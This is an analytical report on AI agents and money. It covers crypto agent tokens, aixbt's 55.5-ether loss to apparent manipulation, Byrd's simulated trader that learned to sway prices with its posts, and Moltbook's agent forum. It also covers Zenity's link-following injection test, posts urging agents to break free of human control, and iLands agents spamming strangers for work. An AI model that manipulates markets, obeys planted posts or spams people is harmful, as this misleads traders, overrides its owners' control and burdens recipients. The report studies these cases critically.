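The projects' own investments did better. Their treasuries, the wallets that hold a project's funds, were $34.3 million ahead in total, counting both completed sales and paper gains. But a treasury's profit did not reliably reach token holders. Aiccelerate DAO's treasury was ahead while its holders as a group were behind, and the reverse was true at Truth Terminal. Token prices also had little to do with what a treasury contained. Axelrod, an agent on Virtuals, had a peak market capitalisation of $22.7 million, but its treasury never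 held more than $2,244.

Yu and colleagues compare the pattern of winners and losers to that of Ponzi schemes but say they are not accusing anyone, since platforms do not necessarily promise returns or plan for late buyers to pay early ones. They interpret the pattern as a sign of an immature market. Investors in the sector would prefer that interpretation, but the data do not contradict it. A bonding curve and a 1% fee are enough to concentrate gains even if no one intends fraud.

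### How aixbt lost its ether

The aixbt account comments on crypto markets on X. It launched on Virtuals in late 2024 with its own token, and people who hold enough of the token can use its analysis tool. On 18 March 2025, the account sent a stranger about 55.5 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), worth roughly $100,000.

Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the agent's account posted that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon". According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the attacker appeared to have coaxed the agent into the transfer through a series of posts. The account's maintainer, known as rxbt, denied this. He said that an intruder had got into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation".

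The account's confession is poor evidence. A language model can write a plausible story about an event without any record of how it happened. The account also put the loss at 30 ether, then switched to promising better security after a server move. The maintainer could check the logs, but he had a reason to defend the agent, whose token fell by more than 21% that day. The Block noted the lack of a detailed technical account of the attack.

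The dashboard explanation is more likely on the available evidence, but the software may also have been partly at fault. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an entry in its incident database, combines the two explanations, reporting that the intruder got in through the dashboard and that malicious prompts then triggered the transfer. If so, two queued messages were enough to move $100,000, and no person or spending limit stopped them. The money came from a "simulation wallet" that the project used for model portfolios. AIXBT had more control over spending than Truth Terminal ever did, and the attacker exploited that control.

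### MOLT's 1,800% rise

A memecoin called MOLT appeared in late January 2026 alongside the launch of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. DL News' *What is Moltbook?* could not confirm that the Moltbook team was involved with the token. According to ChainCatcher's *Data* bulletin, MOLT rose by 1,800% in 24 hours, to a market capitalisation of $23.85 million. That implies a value of about $1.26 million the day before.

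The last and largest part of this rise, from about $8.5 million to a peak of $25 million, came within about 20 minutes of Marc Andreessen following Moltbook's account on X. ChainCatcher says that he triggered it, which fits the timing. Reports often attribute the rise to the agents' strange posts, but no agent had to write anything for this part of it. The official account of Base, the blockchain on which MOLT trades, also posted about the token, and the crypto billionaire Justin Sun appeared to endorse it after an exchange announced plans to list it.

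MOLT reached $93 million and then fell by 75%. A later, undated snapshot on Zerion's *Moltbook (MOLT)* page values it at $1.41 million, close to its value before the 1,800% rise. Bitquery's *MOLT (Moltbook) Token on Base* page shows a price of $0.000025, which would put the token's total value at about $2.5 million. At either valuation, someone who bought at the peak and held lost at least 97%.

Others used the excitement to launch their own tokens. On 2 February alone, people and agents created 21,870 tokens on Clanker, another launch platform, according to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*.

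### A simulated trader that learned to post

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) uses a simulated market to study whether an AI could learn to move prices with posts without being told to. This is hard to study in a live market, partly because the experiment might be securities fraud. The simulation replays real orders from the Nasdaq stock exchange for eight stocks and one fund over five days, and adds two software traders.

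One trader learns by trial and error. About every 30 seconds, it produces two numbers. One determines how many shares it buys or sells, and the other, between −1 and 1, sets how positive its next post will be. A small language model, Llama 3.2, then writes a post with that sentiment. The other trader, the target, reads a sample of posts about once a minute, classifies each as positive, neutral or negative, and trades in the direction of the prevailing sentiment. The learning trader's only reward is the percentage change in its portfolio's value. Byrd did not instruct it to mislead anyone or tell it what its two numbers meant.

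Byrd ran the pair 180 times without the posts and 180 times with them. With the posts, the learning trader's average daily profit rose about 50%, from $533 to $803, with gains for seven of the nine securities. The target's losses grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to use its posts to influence prices in its own favour.

The result is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from the 50% figure. Byrd inferred the effect on prices from the profits and did not report it directly. For most securities, profits varied by more than a thousand dollars from run to run. If the runs were independent, the $270 gain would be about 1.4 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of two, though a day-by-day comparison might give stronger evidence. 14% of the target's small loss is only about $2.50 a day, so nearly all the extra profit must have come from the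 replayed orders. Those orders cannot react, whereas live traders could have changed their bids or stopped trading.

Byrd also tested the pair on the same hour of trading the learner had trained on. When the learner traded alone on unseen data, its average profit dropped from over $500 to about $20. The target could not learn to ignore the posts, and Byrd suggests replacing it with one that can. The simulation still shows how manipulation can arise without a malicious operator, because a profit-seeking program that controls what other traders read has a reason to use that control.

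### Do the posts move prices?

Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical features and potential value accumulation path*, argues that aixbt does cause surges, especially in AI tokens with a market capitalisation below $100 million. The figures usually quoted come from BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate*, which reports that 48% of the 416 tokens aixbt had promoted went up, and that the average return was 19%. Since more than half did not rise, a few very large winners may account for the average.

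A token that rises after aixbt posts about it may already have been rising. Yu and colleagues describe aixbt as drawing its signals from social media sentiment and blockchain data, so it is likely to pick tokens that people are already buying and talking about. In that case, the price rise would lead to the post. Agent tokens also rose and fell together, so almost any list of picks would have looked good in a good month.

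Traders can also buy a token, pay or persuade an account to mention it, and then sell to people who buy after the mention, as traders did when they got Truth Terminal to talk about GOAT. In that case, the same traders are behind both the early purchases and the post. *The Role of Twitter in Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dumps* (Ardia and Bluteau, 2023) found that promotion on Twitter drew attention to such schemes and had notable effects on returns before the pump.

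Survivorship bias further inflates the agents' record. With thousands of agents recommending tokens, some will have a run of successes by luck, and those agents attract followers and articles. The price data may also omit tokens that stopped trading, which would exclude the worst recommendations.

There is better evidence for human influencers and simple bots. A study described by Indiana University's Kelley School of Business found that tokens returned an average of 1.83% in the day after a crypto influencer's tweet, but that the cumulative return after 30 days was −6.53%. This pattern would be expected if tweets bring in buyers without adding any value, but it would also appear if influencers tweeted near the end of a rally.

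To address reverse causation, Ding and colleagues compared the number of traders in pump.fun tokens, minute by minute for half an hour before and after the first automated comment, with the number in tokens of the same age that never had such comments. After the comments began, participation was about 116% higher than the comparison implied. This is the strongest evidence here that machine-written posts bring in traders, but it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. That assumption could fail, because a creator who switches on a comment bot may start buying from hidden wallets in the same minute. In this test, the study also measured the number of traders, not price changes, and the comments were slogans on the token's own page, unlike aixbt's market commentary.

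The standard tool for prices is an event study, which compares a token's return with what the market would have led one to expect. The abnormal return in period t is:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the token's return, M is the market's, and α and β come from an earlier period without the event. Suppose β is 1.5, α is zero and the market rises 4% in an hour. A token that rises 10% in that hour has an abnormal return of 4%, because the market accounts for 6%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several periods.

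This calculation cannot show that an event caused a price change if the price was already moving. *Pricing the Unprovable* (2026) applies it to the cryptocurrency Zcash, using hourly returns and bitcoin as the market benchmark. It reports a cumulative abnormal return of about −16% in the 24 hours after news that past exploitation of a flaw could not be ruled out. But the price was already falling, and the paper does not claim that the news caused the drop.

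An event study of aixbt would have to start with all of the account's posts, including deleted ones, and use only the first mention of each token. Hourly prices would be too coarse for small tokens. *Forex trading and Twitter* (2018) used one-minute prices and calculated separate returns for different groups of Twitter users. Separating returns this way would also help distinguish aixbt from the accounts that echo it. The benchmark should be other AI agent tokens, because a comparison with bitcoin would not account for a boom confined to those tokens. Tokens that later failed would have to stay in the sample. The researchers would also need to know who bought in the minutes before each post and whether the operator held the token or took payment.

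An operator could run a cleaner test by having the agent publish a random selection of its drafts. If aixbt drafted 200 posts about small tokens and published a random 100, the two groups of posts would differ only by chance and in whether they were published. A clear difference in the tokens' average returns between the groups would then be the effect of the posts.

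## How much Moltbook's agents did on their own

Truth Terminal and aixbt post alongside people on X, but Moltbook, a forum that opened on 28 January 2026, accepts posts only from AI agents and lets people watch. Within days its agents were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity" (Li, *The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026), and traders bid up the MOLT token. Much of the activity was automated, but people set up the agents, could dictate any post and could run many accounts at once. Outside observers still have no reliable way to tell which posts a person told an agent to make.

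### How agents joined and posted

Moltbook resembles Reddit. Agents publish posts in topic communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. Votes count toward a reputation score called karma. Agents usually joined through OpenClaw, the assistant software described earlier. Owners extend OpenClaw with "skills", which are text files containing instructions for the model on how to use a service.

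Zerhoudi and colleagues describe how an agent joins Moltbook. The owner installs the Moltbook skill, the agent registers with a single request to the site's server, and the owner confirms the registration by email and with a post on X. The skill also has the agent add an item to its heartbeat checklist: if 30 minutes have passed since the last visit, fetch a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it.

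Moltbook's staff can edit that file whenever they like, so they partly influence decisions that look like the agent's own. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to the site's instructions in 40 days. New rate limits and content filters changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made it a step on the checklist. The number of daily posts halved after Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat in early March.

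The owner can also take over at any point. Zenity Labs' security report *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* notes that an owner can order an OpenClaw agent to publish an exact text, or schedule such posts. Anyone with the agent's API key, which works like a password for software, can post under its name without using a model. Moltbook does not record whether a human wrote a post, as Lai, Woemmel and colleagues note in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026). A post may therefore come from a model on a timer, a model carrying out an order, a fixed script or a person typing.

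### 1.5 million agents, 17,000 human accounts

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents soon after it opened. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that its database was open to anyone. According to Li, the data showed that roughly 17,000 human accounts operated those agents, or about 88 agents per account. Moltbook didn't limit registrations, so a short program could create thousands of agents, and one account could control hundreds. There may have been fewer than 17,000 people behind the accounts. Li found that 31% of the X accounts linked to agents had no followers, which suggests that people had created many of those X accounts just for Moltbook.

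Most registered agents probably never wrote anything. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents, but Lai and colleagues found posts or comments from only 181,585 by mid-June. Their collection contains about 92% of the posts and 58% of the comments the site counted, so it misses some agents that wrote, but too few to explain the gap. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* also states that no human users are in the interaction loop. That was Moltbook's rule, but the site had no way to enforce it.

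Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of active agents, meaning those with at least five posts or comments, had gone silent more than two days before the 40-day data collection ended. The two-day cutoff is strict, since it counts an agent that posts once a week as gone if its last post came three days before the end.

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, as Sobhan reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs and that the price was not public. Curry wrote in *Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands* (2026) that it was unclear at the time whether Moltbook would stay open.

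Moltbook was still online on 5 September 2026, when Lai and colleagues accessed it, but it had become quieter. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) describes a burst of activity in the second week followed by a decline. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.31 million posts from the first 40 days, about 33,000 a day. Moltbook's counter showed 3.3 million posts on 7 June, which implies about 22,000 a day in the three months after those 40 days. The two sources count slightly differently, so the comparison is rough.

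### Reading autonomy from the clock

Li, a management scholar at Tsinghua University, made the most ambitious attempt to separate human influence from the agents' own activity. The idea is that an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals, while a person prompts it whenever the mood strikes. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

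Suppose an agent's gaps are 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the CoV is about 0.02. Another agent's gaps are 0.5, 1, 2 and 20 hours. The mean is 5.9 hours and the standard deviation is about 8.2, so the CoV is about 1.4.

Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. The calculation left out comments, because agents often write them in reaction to something, and covered only authors with at least five posts. Of the 55,932 authors in the first two weeks, 9,838 qualified. Of these, 15.3% (1,510 accounts) leaned autonomous, 54.8% leaned toward human influence, and the rest fell in between. The method can't classify the other 82% of authors, who had fewer than five posts.

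Li then checked whether accounts with irregular timing also advertised more or had different kinds of owners, as they might if irregular timing reveals human involvement. Timing had no statistically significant association with content or ownership, and Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for both. Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of human influence. But the same result would appear if timing did not measure human influence at all, so the method's validation depends almost entirely on an accident.

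### What the shutdown can show

The security breach that exposed the database also took Moltbook offline. Li puts the outage at 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper's methods are almost 68 hours apart. Moltbook reset every agent's login token, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that the human-operated agents came back first.

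The order in which agents came back is weak evidence for that, because every agent needed a person to reconnect it, including those that had always run on a timer. The first agents back were those whose owners noticed first, and an attentive owner might reconnect an agent within minutes and then leave it alone for weeks.

Li also gives a second account, in which the autonomous share rose to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February because heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before the humans did. Both percentages could be right, since one covers six hours and the other several days, but the two explanations contradict each other. The 36.9% baseline is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8% of authors that the study elsewhere classes as human-leaning.

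The outage may itself have produced the irregularity that it was supposed to validate. In the methods section, Li mentions removing only gaps shorter than one second. If the long gap stayed in the data, it would have inflated the CoV of every author who posted both before and after it. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from one 44-hour gap, would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, with a mean of 4.54 hours and a standard deviation of 4.62 hours. Its CoV would be 1.02, so Li's method would label it human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Agents that joined after the restart would have no such gap, so early returners who had posted before the breach would look more irregular than newcomers, whoever was running them.

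### Other reasons for irregular timing

The heartbeat wakes an agent but does not oblige it to post. Zenity Labs quotes Moltbook's file as suggesting that agents post when they have something to share. If an agent posts at random on a fraction p of its heartbeats, its CoV settles at:

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts on a quarter of its heartbeats therefore has a CoV of about 0.87, and it would have to post on more than three quarters of them to get below 0.5. This makes the method a strange test of autonomy, because it favors agents that post nearly every time they wake.

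Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. They read this as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. But agents posting on their own would show the same daily rhythm if they ran on office computers or on laptops that sleep at night, or if their heartbeats were limited to certain hours.

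The table applies Li's thresholds to some invented accounts.

| Account | CoV | Li's label |
|---|---|---|
| Model on a timer, posts about every four hours | 0.02 | Autonomous |
| Model on a timer, posts on a random quarter of heartbeats | 0.87 | Mixed |
| Model on a timer, every four hours for two weeks with a 44-hour outage | 1.02 | Human-influenced |
| Model on a timer, posts hourly from nine to five | 1.77 | Human-influenced |
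| Person's own texts, scheduled every six hours | 0 | Autonomous |

Data from real accounts refute the general assumption that irregular timing means a human is acting. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their data collection, and 99 had irregular timing. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second, which no person could do. These figures include comments, so they do not directly test Li's measure, which uses only posts.

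Regular timing is also an unreliable sign of autonomy, because a script that repeats itself on schedule may run without a language model choosing anything. When Li sorted posts by topic, one group about "CLAW Mint" had a 64% autonomous share. Zhang and colleagues traced a CLAW minting operation in which 136 agent names, apparently under common control, posted an identical piece of code 2,411 times. Li's autonomous-leaning authors also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, nearly twice the six posts they would make if they posted once per heartbeat at the four-hour interval the study assumed.

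Li measured how regularly accounts posted, so the 15.3% could be much too low or too high as an estimate of how many agents ran themselves.

### Where the viral themes came from

Li also looked for the origins of six themes that made headlines by finding the first post with matching keywords for each. Talk of consciousness, the lobster-themed religion of Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion began with irregular accounts, and anti-human manifestos began with a mixed one. Li could not classify the accounts that first posted claims of a secret language or the phrase "my human". Li traced none of the six themes to a clearly autonomous agent.

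That last result is weaker than it sounds because only 15.3% of classifiable authors counted as autonomous. Four authors picked at random would all fall outside that group about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The keywords for consciousness also included "awareness" and "existence", and the first agent to use such a word did not necessarily start a trend.

Li adds that the themes faded after the restart, when people had to reconnect their agents. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But the themes might have faded anyway as the novelty wore off, and Li explains a similar drop differently. The phrase "my human" fell from 17.2% of posts to 4.4%. Moltbook's skill file had invited agents to share something they had helped their human with, and Li attributes the drop to a disruption of such suggestions.

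A human may well have prompted Crustafarianism, but the style of its founding post does not establish that. The post announced, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Li takes the absurd humour and exact numbers as signs of a human writer. However, two copies of Claude had produced an equally absurd religion for Ayrey two years earlier, with no person writing the lines.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work Li cites, found more direct evidence of human involvement. He found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. This evidence does not depend on a theory about timing, but it covers only those screenshots.

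### What owners did

Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 others, whose agents were all more distinctive than the median. Of those surveyed, 50 had changed their agent's setup at some point, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. Roughly half had supplied material of their own.

Owners were involved in different ways. One set his agent to write about food affordability, noticed that it kept responding to the same things, and widened its subject to finance. Another used his agent for promotion and paid little attention to its wording as long as it gained karma and avoided spam flags. This second agent described the division of labour as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". An agent's account of itself reflects how its owner configured it, so this description cannot establish who did what.

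The study also measured how much the agents repeated themselves. On its scale, 0 means identical texts and 0.89 is the distance between two unrelated Reddit posts. Posts that a typical Reddit user made in the same week scored 0.79 for variety, compared with 0.49 for a Moltbook agent's. The agents' score fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. About one agent in eight ranked in the top fifth both for variety and for differing from other agents. Through interviews, the study linked such agents to owners who valued originality and gave them unusual material, such as theology and slug biology.

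This suggests that much of what made an agent interesting came from its owner. Lai and colleagues do not claim that the owners' efforts caused the difference, since those owners may also have used better models. The owners who replied are also likely to be keener than most, as somebody who registered 500 agents with a script is unlikely to have agreed to an interview.

### A third of the comments from four accounts

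The accounts that commented most were under some kind of central control. Li found that four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of those in the period up to 5 February. Nearly all the comments with usable timestamps came on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Zhang and colleagues used a separate archive, in which the same four accounts wrote 28% of all comments.

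Li argues that one person ran all four accounts, and their timing leaves little doubt that they were coordinated. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which is evidence against a single operator, though one person using many prompts could also produce that variety. In either case, software wrote and posted the comments faster than any human could, and a human presumably planned the campaign.

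The four accounts' share then fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. In the abstract, Li attributes the fall to an intervention by the platform, but does not describe one in the paper, and writes in the main text only that the accounts effectively stopped. Li's method of collecting comments also changed at that point. Li collected every comment up to 5 February, but then gave priority to posts with many comments, whereas the four accounts had mostly targeted new posts with few upvotes. In the full dataset, 39% of comments have no author name. The accounts probably did slow down or stop, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

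Three of the four also wrote some of the site's highest-scoring posts. Zhang and colleagues classify these posts as social engineering, or attempts to manipulate the reader, because they urged agents to "awaken" and break free of human control. Across the site, posts that their pattern-matching software flagged as attacks scored 309 on average, compared with 51 for other posts. The researchers conclude from this gap that Moltbook's ranking system amplified manipulation.

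The scores look manipulated. The top post had 730,718 upvotes when the dataset contained 27,269 agents, or about 27 votes per agent. Another post in the same data described a flaw that let one program cast many votes at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues later collected a larger dataset in which no post had more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook had presumably corrected the scores or deleted the posts. The top four posts supplied over half the total score of all flagged posts. Without them, the average would be at most about 136, and possibly no higher than the average for other posts. The higher average for flagged posts is therefore poor evidence that agents liked being manipulated.

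### Few replies and unequal attention

Agents rarely answered one another. Reciprocity is the share of links between accounts that go both ways, where A comments on B's posts and B comments on A's. Zhang and colleagues measured it at 4.1%, Zerhoudi and colleagues at 3.3% and Li at 1.1%. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite figures of 22% to 60% for human platforms. They also found that 91% of Moltbook accounts that posted never commented under their own posts.

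Reciprocity was probably low because of how agents find posts. In Li's data, 86% of first contacts between two agents began with a new post that had fewer than ten upvotes, and the first comment typically arrived within a minute. A program that starts up, reads the newest posts and responds to one of them has little occasion to interact with the same agent again. Low reciprocity is therefore evidence against the idea that the agents had formed a society, but it does not show whether people were prompting them.

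Attention was very unequal. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). Upvotes were even more concentrated. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the top 1% of agents collected 43.5% of them. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000, had written four posts. A post's votes were almost unrelated to its length, and an agent's karma was almost unrelated to how active it was.

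*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks agents by betweenness, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others in the network. A culture magazine's account came first and its "Editor-in-Chief" third. Others near the top offered software tools for agents or helped agents launch tokens and tip with them. Several of the best-connected agents were therefore advertising a product or project, as people often do on social media.

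Lai and colleagues found that agents whose posts differed more from everyone else's received replies somewhat more often, with a rank correlation of 0.33. If owners supply much of that originality, they are also responsible for some of this attention.

### When posts changed what other agents did

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises research in which agents shifted their content towards what got upvoted. Lai and colleagues found that in weeks when a community had more original agents, the other agents there wrote more varied posts. The effect was small, and a shared topic or news event could have influenced both groups.

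Zenity Labs produced clearer evidence with a harmless test. Its researchers published posts on Moltbook that led agents to visit a web page the researchers controlled, which only logged the visits. In under a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. The number of addresses may differ from the number of agents, since several agents can share an address and a single agent can change its own. The test needs no comparison group because hardly anyone would have found the page without the posts.

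The test shows that text from a stranger can make agents act outside the forum without their owners asking for it. Following a link is a small action, though, and the test does not show how many agents would have done something costly or dangerous. Zhang and colleagues had found only written replies. Of the replies to posts they flagged as attacks, 4.9% were compliant, 7.5% were defensive, and 17% treated the post as a topic for philosophical discussion.

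Zenity Labs found no evidence of large-scale collaboration among the agents and judged that far fewer were active than Moltbook's publicity implied. The researchers treat their count as a lower limit because spam buried new posts within minutes and many agents never saw them. Some of the agents that did see them published their own variations.

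## Agents that try to earn their own running costs

Most of the money in the cases so far came from trading in tokens. An agent without a token has to persuade strangers to donate, buy something or pay for its work, or else collect a share of a platform's advertising revenue. It may not need much money. In the summer of 2026, agents on a platform called iLands began emailing journalists to ask for work. According to the founder, the average agent cost about 23 cents a day to run, but the company was still paying much of that, and many of the emails complained of a lack of customers. Agents in a project called AI Village have the best-documented earnings, but the money came largely from people who were watching and helping them, and it went to charity.

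### What an agent has to earn

To support itself, an agent must earn at least as much from donations, services, advertising and sales as it spends on model use, hosting, accounts and identity checks. Model use can vary widely for the same behaviour. For example, Harbour Clerk, the invented joke account, uses up to 240,000 tokens a day if it starts fresh at each heartbeat and up to 4.8 million if it keeps its full history. The table assumes a price of $1 per million tokens, a server at $10 a month and a 30-day month.

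| Monthly item | Fresh start each time | Full history each time |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | $7.20 | $144 |
| Server | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $17.20 | $154 |
| $20 sales needed | 1 | 8 |

The table leaves out the cost of human time. If Dana spends an hour a month getting the account past identity checks and values her time at $30, that hour costs more than everything else in the cheaper version combined.

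Suppose Harbour Clerk looks for customers by email. If each pitch costs c to write and send, a fraction p of recipients buy, and a sale brings in s, the campaign covers its costs when:

p × s > c

An agent that spends 5 cents on each pitch and earns $20 per sale can cover the cost of its pitches with one buyer in 400. If the other 399 people each spend a minute on the email, they lose more than six and a half hours in total, none of which appears in the agent's budget. JayJay makes the same complaint in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, after getting two such pitches for a database product, one from an iLands agent offering a $20 research brief. The emails were relevant, well informed and open about being from AI, but they cost the sender little to produce, and he still had to read them.

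### The iLands agents and their shrinking balances

PawLogic launched iLands in late July 2026. Users create agents, and the platform supplies what the agents need to act on the internet (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). Each agent has a balance of credits, which it spends whenever it thinks, writes or uses a tool. iLands calls these credits tokens, but they are neither cryptocurrency nor the tokens that model companies bill for.

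By September, the agents were writing to journalists, academics and lawyers. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen pitches in three days, most offering to do the writer's research for around $25. The writer, a freelancer, disliked being undercut. Other agents offered to fact-check an article for $20, to describe what was visible on street view maps, or to explain what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for a donation or paid work. The agents, or whatever they used to find addresses, had evidently chosen someone likely to be sympathetic.

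An agent called Yun wrote to the news site Futurism that its service listing had "zero orders in 26 days" (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*). It added that its budget drained with every action, "which makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me". Nobody outside the company has checked Yun's sales record. The claim is plausible, since other iLands agents also wrote that almost nobody was buying, but Yun was asking for its first $20 and so had a reason to say it had earned nothing.

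PawLogic designed the "survival mechanic" rule. According to its press release, *iLands launches* (2026), an agent with no credits left goes dormant but keeps its history and assets. The founder, Kaixin Tang, calls this state "Deep Rest" and says it is recoverable, so it is milder than the emails suggest. Tang also wrote that the company "didn't invent token scarcity", because computing and electricity cost money. They do, but PawLogic chose to show the agents these costs, set their starting balances and decided what happens at zero. It could have charged users a subscription instead, and Yun would have had no reason to plead.

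Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. According to Tangermann, he told another recipient, the AI researcher Cameron Berg, that no human had specified whom to target or how to frame the message. Outsiders cannot check these claims, but they may well be correct. A model with an email tool, a falling balance and information that work earns credits could email Sebo without being instructed to. The company still made the decisions that led to the emails, as it showed by adding an unsubscribe link after people complained.

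According to the founder's figures, which the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) reproduced on Mastodon on 10 September, about 1,000 credits correspond to $1 of computing, new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 credits, and the average agent spends about 230 credits (23 cents) a day. At that rate, the starting balance lasts about 13 to 43 days. A $20 sale would pay for about 87 more days if the agent could convert all of it at 1,000 credits per dollar.

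Breaking even looks harder for the platform as a whole, where more than 27,000 agents spend a total of about $6,200 a day, at 23 cents each. They would have to make about 310 sales of $20 every day to cover that from outside work.

Only 173 agents, or about 0.6%, were in Deep Rest, but this is weak evidence that the others were earning their running costs. The app had been open to the public for about six weeks, and many agents must have been newer than that. The largest starting balance alone would last nearly six weeks, and Tang said the company was also covering a lot of the cost itself. The average may be misleading too, since a few busy agents could account for most of the spending while thousands of others sat almost idle.

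PawLogic reports that the agents traded actively with each other during a three-week beta test, hiring each other and lending credits. One group, called Sanctuary, pooled credits to rescue members close to dormancy, and began keeping IOUs when the platform limited daily transfers. Another agent spent most of its earnings studying architecture, earned almost nothing from it and went dormant. Other agents then spent credits to light virtual candles for it. The company presents these stories as signs of a society forming. This activity doesn't help the agents as a group meet their running costs, because a credit that one agent gives another leaves the total unchanged, and spending credits on candles reduces it.

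It is unclear who would end up with the money from a sale. Tedium concludes that the agents were trying to pay for their own tokens, not to enrich their creators, while Koebler writes that the people running them could in theory profit. According to PawLogic's release, the payment stays with the agent. But an agent that spends its earnings on credits is paying PawLogic, which pays the model and server companies. PawLogic also plans to train models on records of what agents do, so it may have a reason to keep them running even if they never find a customer.

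### Kudzu, Tenner and the locked doors

Agents outside such a platform have to find their own markets. In August 2026 the news site 404 Media received an email signed by an agent called Kudzu. *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) summarises Kudzu's account that a human had told it to earn money, spent $147.17 on computing, and got nothing back. Kudzu said it had tried six markets and found that other software already did for free everything it could do. This is the clearest statement of income that any of these agents has produced, though it is self-reported.

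Another agent, Tenner, emailed the security expert Bruce Schneier a more detailed account of what had gone wrong. Schneier published the email on 2 September 2026 in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. Tenner's operator had supposedly given it a server, a wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to raise that to $10. It was not allowed to use the operator's identity, forge documents or deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asked.

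By its own account, Tenner never reached an identity check. Captchas stopped it at several social networks. GitHub and Hacker News treated its internet address as suspicious because it belonged to a data centre. A forum deleted its post because the account was less than a week old. Payment and freelancing sites were no use because money would take two days to arrive. Tenner found a job market built for AI agents, which accepted a wallet it had created thirty seconds earlier. But the advertised rewards were about twice what the clients had set aside, and the only task that paid quickly enough required a stake of $13.27 for a chance to earn $10.50.

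This result partly reflects a short deadline, though Tenner's email presents it as a discovery about where the internet's real defences are. A two-day payment delay and a seven-day age limit would stop an agent with 24 hours but only delay one with a month. The agent with more time would get further and might then face the identity checks that Tenner never saw, which it would need a person to pass. The budget should therefore count an operator's name and documents as an input, even if they cost nothing.

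It is also uncertain how autonomous Tenner was. When a reader suggested that such emails might come from a person pretending to be an AI, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails he had published read like AI writing. They would also read that way if a person had asked a chatbot to write them.

Agents could in principle sell to one another instead, which would not require passing captchas or getting journalists' attention. In *How to Win Friends and Influence Non-People*, Liss tried this on Moltbook with an agent that advertised a blockchain backup service as a way for agents to preserve themselves. Dozens of agents praised the idea, but most never acted on it. The agent had more success when it challenged others to prove that they had real agency. Some then handed over their persona files, which is alarming for their owners but brought in no revenue.

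### What platforms pay for attention

An agent that earned a share of advertising revenue would not need to find customers, because the platform would pay it. These payments can be much larger than any sum in an iLands agent's budget. In September 2026, X sued over at least $278,000 in creator payouts to six coordinated accounts. People ran those accounts, so the case shows how large the payouts can be but isn't evidence that an agent has earned that much.

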